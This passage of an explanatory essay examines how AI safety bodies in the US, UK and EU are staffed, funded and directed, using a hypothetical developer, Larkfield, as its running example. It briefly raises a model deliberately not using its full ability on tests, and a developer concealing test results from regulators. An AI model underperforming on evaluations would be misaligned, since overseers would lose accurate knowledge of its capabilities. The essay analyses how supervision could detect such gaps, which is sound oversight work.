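In 1988, Congress limited its own interference in military base closures by creating a 12-member commission to choose which bases to close. No more than half of the commission's staff could be people who had worked for the Defense Department. The defense secretary and Congress could each accept or reject the list only as a whole. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly defeated an attempt to reject the list.

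The commission had real independence, but Epstein and O'Halloran note that this arrangement still served politicians. Congress limited it to closures that would pay for themselves within six years, a rule one member had proposed to protect Fort Monroe in his district. The fort was full of old refuse, including unexploded Civil War shells, so the cost of cleaning it up would have taken far longer than six years to recover.

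Withholding a finding does more damage than overruling it in public. If a minister published a test result and allowed Larkfield to release its model anyway, legislators and critics could challenge the decision. If the minister kept the result secret, nobody outside government would know there was anything to challenge. If a result had to stay secret, the testers could still send it to a few legislators in confidence. They would then have more reason to do careful work, since a minister could no longer suppress a result entirely.

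### Does agency design work as intended?

*Agency Design and Political Control* (Berry and Gersen, 2017) argues that scholars had almost no quantitative evidence that an agency's design affects how it responds to politicians. Studies usually looked at one agency at a time, and an agency's structure rarely changes, so they had little variation in design to examine. Comparing agencies is also difficult, because it is hard to say whether a pollution rule is more "responsive" than a decision to block a merger.

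Berry and Gersen compared how agencies give out money, a task many of them share. Their data cover about $25 trillion in non-defence federal spending between 1984 and 2007. They examined whether the amount each congressional district received from each agency changed when the district's representative joined or left the president's party. Comparing the same district and agency over time separates politics from an agency's normal work. For example, a housing agency may always give more to cities, whichever party represents them.

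These changes were larger at agencies with more political appointees among their senior staff. For each 22-percentage-point increase in the share of appointees, the funding gain for a district that moved into the president's party grew by about 6.7 percentage points. At agencies with the smallest shares, such a move made no significant difference in funding.

Agencies with more appointees who needed Senate approval responded more to the majority party in the House, while those with more appointees chosen by the president alone responded more to the president's party. Presidents tend to put more appointees into agencies they expect to resist them, so the measured effect is probably too small.

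Other features of agency design had few reliable effects. Agencies run by boards or commissions seemed more responsive to the House majority, but the data included only four of them. Berry and Gersen could not test the effect of public comment procedures, because these apply to every agency and have no close equivalent in awarding grants. Their study supports the idea that politicians can control agencies through appointments, but it does not test McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's main claim about procedures. It measures responsiveness but not expertise, so it cannot show how much technical competence politicians give up for control.

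Appointments also give a president only limited control over an agency. Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues that an appointee may make concessions to permanent staff to keep their cooperation and hide weaknesses as a manager. Another may shut the staff out and fail to use what they know. A president can therefore choose an agency's leaders and still end up with policies that reflect its staff's views, or with policies that waste their expertise.

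Evidence on procedures is less favourable to the theory. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) tested whether public comments helped the groups Congress had meant to help when it changed how Medicare pays doctors. If legislators had "stacked the deck", the agency should have listened most to doctors who would gain from the reform, but it responded more to those who expected their fees to fall. Balla notes that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, but this procedure did not work as the theory predicts.

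Politicians may be unable to foresee what a procedure will do. Gould and Pozen (2022) argue similarly that the effects of structural choices in constitutions are often hard to predict and can change with circumstances. Agency procedures are narrower and easier to revise, so legislators may predict their effects better. The 1976 rule on base closures did roughly what its supporters wanted. But in 1988 Congress wanted some bases to close and had to exempt the commission's recommendations from the rule.

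Politicians may also choose an agency's design for reasons unrelated to the trade-off between control and expertise. The political scientist Terry Moe, as summarised by Wikisum, argues that the winners of a political fight worry about losing the next election. They therefore protect a new agency from their future opponents by limiting political appointments, favouring professional staff and making its decisions more like a court's. An agency's independence is thus weak evidence that anyone wanted it to be competent, even if it looks like an attempt to put experts in charge. Its designers might have preferred something quite different on technical grounds, and its opponents may also demand changes before they let the law pass.

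### When the trade-off disappears

If officials want exactly what legislators want, political uncertainty disappears and the legislature can safely give them full independence. Gailmard and Patty think such complete agreement is exceptional. Air safety comes close because almost everyone wants fewer crashes. Preventing an AI-assisted biological attack might too, but people would disagree more about how long to delay a useful model.

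A procedure can also improve both control and expertise. De Figueiredo, Spiller and Urbiztondo, whose paper Wikisum summarises, study how procedures let previously excluded groups take part. A new group may tell politicians that an agency is drifting and also tell the agency something it did not know. In the simplified example, a procedure that halves both kinds of uncertainty cuts *T* from 4 to 2 and *P* from 1 to 0.5. The best level of independence is still 0.8, but the legislature's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

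Even a procedure that only improves oversight can encourage expertise. If legislators could spot drift more easily and *P* fell from 1 to 0.25 while *T* stayed at 4, the best level of independence would rise from 0.8 to 0.94. Politicians who can see what an agency is doing can more safely give it freedom. But if they use every report as an excuse to intervene, officials will again have little reason to become experts.

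Whether a procedure has these benefits depends on what participants reveal. Giving Larkfield a right to complain about the regulator would inform legislators, but the company could call the regulator's demands excessive without mentioning its own test results. A legislature could require any developer that complains about a safety test to give the regulator its full records for that test. Legislators would still hear about an overzealous regulator, and the regulator would see the 70 break-ins if Larkfield complained.

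## Who staffs and directs the AI safety bodies

None of the three main AI safety bodies has the independence of a central bank. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, AISI to a British ministry and the AI Office to the European Commission. Each parent organisation controls the body's budget and chooses its head. The bodies differ more in resources than in independence. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

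| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably fewer than 40 specialists, judging by its budget | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About 140 in all (2026) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | Usual federal ceiling just under $200,000 a year | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year in advertised technical posts | EU contract scale, starting at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month for graduates |
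| Legal basis | No law of its own | No law of its own | Commission decision of 2024, with enforcement powers from the AI Act |
| Head answers to | Director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary | Ministers and senior officials in the science and technology department | Senior Commission officials and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen |
| Who can remove the head | The administration | The department, under civil service rules | The Commission, under EU staff rules |
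| Who decides on publication | The administration | AISI and its department, within the terms agreed with developers | The Commission, within the Act's confidentiality rules |

The CAISI estimate is based on a cost of $250,000 a year per specialist in salary and overheads. At that rate, 40 specialists would use up CAISI's whole budget, leaving nothing for computing, though other agencies can lend it staff. The AI Office's total includes lawyers and officials who promote AI in European industry, so its technical team is much smaller than 140. Developers have advertised research posts at $300,000 to more than $500,000 a year, excluding shares.

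### Hiring from the companies under test

If Larkfield gave a regulator the logs of all 200 Harbour tasks, an official would have to work out whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill, because a tool crashed or because it didn't use its full ability. Few people outside the developers have read enough such logs to tell.

Governments have recruited from AI developers. The UK's AISI hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led the US institute's safety work in 2024, previously ran a research team at OpenAI.

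The move can be very expensive for the person who makes it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer earns $400,000 a year and will receive another $600,000 in shares if she stays two more years. At CAISI she might earn $195,000 a year. Spending those two years there would cost her $410,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, or about $1 million.

Some people accept such a pay cut because they care about the work or want to influence policy. AISI has built a large team despite paying well below what developers pay. It can also offer staff the chance to test unreleased models from several competing developers, which no single company can.

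Nationality rules shrink the pool further, because the EU normally hires only citizens of its member states. This excludes most of the American and British researchers who have worked at frontier developers. The United States partly solves the pay problem for academics through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a university researcher work at a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension, while the university continues to pay some or all of their salary. The scheme doesn't cover employees of private companies.

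### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. The administration pushed him out four days after he started, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Mitchell (2026) was the first to report the change, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* on 23 April. She wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Fall would bring the "scientific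 leadership" the centre needed.

The department did not mention Anthropic in that explanation. But according to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

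Burns had a conflict of interest because he would have overseen tests of models made by his former colleagues and by their competitors. Giving up his shares removed his financial stake, but he could still have favoured old friends or hoped to return to the company. Google or xAI might also have hesitated to show an unreleased model to someone who had just left a rival.

However, almost anyone with Burns's experience would have similar ties, and he had already made a large financial sacrifice to deal with his. The department knew where he had worked when it chose him, which makes it more likely that the objection was to Anthropic in particular than to hiring from industry. An engineer at Larkfield considering a job at CAISI could reasonably conclude that she might lose it even if she sold her shares, especially if her company later fell out with the government.

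Fall left CAISI in July after about three months, and the administration did not explain why. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was the third head to leave in about a year. According to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026), Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI had also lost influence inside the government before Fall resigned. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not.

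### Rules on shares and changing jobs

American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. An employee with shares in Larkfield can sell them, stay out of decisions about the company or ask for a waiver. A separate ethics rule generally keeps new employees away from specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, though their agency can make an exception. This rule could have kept Burns out of tests involving one of the most important developers.

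Former government employees can never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Neither rule stops them from taking a job at a developer immediately. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year.

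Temporary advisers can keep more of their outside interests. While David Sacks was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he was a "special government employee", a status that limited him to 130 days of service. In 2025 the White House gave him waivers that let him work on policy while keeping some technology investments. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did not serve the 130 days consecutively, and that he then became co-chair of the President's science council. Sacks had less direct access to companies' secrets than Burns would have had, but his advice could affect every AI company at once.

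In Britain, civil servants must declare relevant interests, and senior ones need approval for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. The government can attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying. EU staff may not hold a stake in a company they oversee if the stake could compromise their independence. They must also tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

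Stricter rules could make hiring harder. If AISI banned its testers from working for any frontier developer for two years after they left, they would be unable to work for most of the employers who would pay for their skills. A narrower rule could let a former tester join Larkfield but bar her from its dealings with government. If a regulator needed a complete ban, it could pay her salary during the ban.

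### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the leaders of his AI task force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

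According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are also members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. None of the four leaders came from AI research. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes Clayton as a lawyer with an engineering degree who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

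N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, drawing on a copy of the group's charter obtained by Politico, reports that the members also include officials from the National Security Agency and the health department. Under the charter, the group is to recommend how government and companies should prepare for threats from AI. Its report must cover civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter specifically names biosecurity and the water supply as areas of risk.

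Wiles can extend the task force's 120-day term or move its functions to another agency. The task force's authority therefore depends on the President and his staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

Through the task force's direct line to the President, a finding about Larkfield could within hours reach someone able to act on it. The task force also includes officials whose agencies can demand documents, run classified tests and enforce consumer law, while CAISI can do only some of this and must ask for access.

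CAISI's position is less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, but they did not name the office. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. CAISI's testers might now have to satisfy two sets of superiors, only one of which is in the formal chain of command.

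The companies that signed September's White House agreement are building their own system of checks. They aim to have the promised internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They also want to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept the agreement. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. CAISI could check a sample of the auditors' work, but the one-page agreement, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), does not give it that job.

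### Putting CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI without a specific law, so a future secretary could close it or change its purpose. The bill that a House committee advanced in the summer would make it permanent. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want a competent tester, but it also has a commercial reason to support the centre, because a strong federal body could weaken the case for separate state rules.

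A law could list CAISI's duties and set a budget target, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. It could also require the centre to publish each assessment within 60 days unless the Commerce Secretary gave Congress written reasons for a delay. Under such a rule, the members of Congress who began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing would have received an answer without a dispute over who was entitled to one.

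Giving the director job security would be harder. Congress could set a fixed term, but courts have limited its power to stop a president from dismissing executive officials. A law could instead require the administration to explain a dismissal to Congress, which wouldn't have saved Burns's job but would have documented the reason.

### The AI Office's lead scientific adviser

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned a senior post of lead scientific adviser. The adviser would guide the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models and work closely with its safety unit on testing. Unlike the 60 outside experts on the Scientific Panel, the adviser would be on staff and could follow a model from week to week.

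If Larkfield told the AI Office that its model completed only 3% of the Harbour tasks, a lawyer might accept the figure because it answered the question in the letter. The adviser could ask who wrote the requests, whether anyone had tried disguising them and how long each attempt lasted.

The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 but had not filled it by August 2025, when the Act's duties for model developers began. It is unclear whether it has filled the post since. An adviser could only recommend an evaluation or a fine, because the Commission makes those decisions.

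### Following one company over time

Clayton has suggested that AI oversight could borrow from the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks continuously, with a dedicated team following each one all year. In 2014 it had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important banking groups. The teams read documents, interview staff and occasionally investigate one subject in depth.

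The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the country. They have offices on site, watch routine work and can enter the control room without an appointment. AI supervisors might not need to be based at a developer, because they could read most of the relevant records remotely. They might still visit to examine a model's weights, so that the company didn't have to send out copies.

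At Larkfield, a continuous supervisor might notice that engineers ran the Harbour test 12 times in March but only twice in April. If she asked why, she could learn that they had stopped soon after the disguised requests succeeded. A quarterly summary of test results probably wouldn't mention that engineers had stopped running a test.

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should give supervisors this much discretion only when no other form of regulation would work, supervision can achieve the goal, and the goal is important enough to justify the risk of trusting officials with so much power. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The small number of developers limits the staff needed, but five teams of 15 to 20 people would still require 75 to 100 specialists. CAISI's whole budget would pay for only 40, and AISI would have to commit most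 of its technical staff.

The best evidence that supervision works comes from banking. In 1983, a regulator of American savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners did not move with it. Lenders in that region then faced fewer examinations. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in the *Review of Financial Studies*, found that these lenders took more risks and were more likely to fail. The move was unrelated to how risky the lenders were, so the loss of examiners is a plausible cause.

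The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in the *Journal of Finance*, compared these banks with similar ones that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that received more attention had less volatile earnings and fewer problem loans, without growing more slowly or making less profit. Neither study isolates the effect of keeping the same team at one company, because both measure how much supervision a bank received. More frequent visits by different examiners might have worked just as well.

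Familiarity can also make supervisors more lenient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failures. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to disagree with their superiors. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings that she said showed colleagues being too gentle with the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account of why it had fired her, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

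Being on site doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, although NRC inspectors had been working there. Supervisors who do find problems may not insist on fixes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

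Regulators try to limit this closeness by rotating inspectors. The NRC generally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. That would be far too long in AI, where an inspector might see dozens of models in that time. A regulator could also have a separate team examine one issue, such as disguised requests, at every developer. If that team found a weakness at Larkfield that the regular supervisors had excused, their superiors could ask them why.

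### Independence and expertise in practice

Gailmard and Patty predict that officials are less likely to become experts when their jobs are insecure and their superiors may ignore what they learn. CAISI's recent history fits this prediction, since its directors have left quickly and it has largely stopped publishing. But its small budget could also explain much of this weakness, because a centre that could afford only 40 specialists would struggle even if its director's job were secure.

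AISI fits the theory less well. No law protects it and ministers can redirect it, yet it has more technical staff than CAISI could pay for. British politicians may have given it enough freedom in practice for experts to expect their work to matter. Alternatively, its budget and access to unreleased models may have been enough to attract them, whatever ministers did.

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, although the Commission has kept it inside its own hierarchy. The Office can demand Larkfield's logs, but AISI may have more people able to interpret them.

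The three bodies differ in independence, funding, pay, nationality rules and legal powers all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of independence. Political interference may have driven experts away from CAISI, or politicians may have found it easy to interfere because the centre was already small and had few defenders. Changes within one body would be more informative. If Congress gave CAISI a much larger budget but left its director as easy to remove as before, and good candidates still turned the job down, job insecurity would become a more convincing explanation than money.
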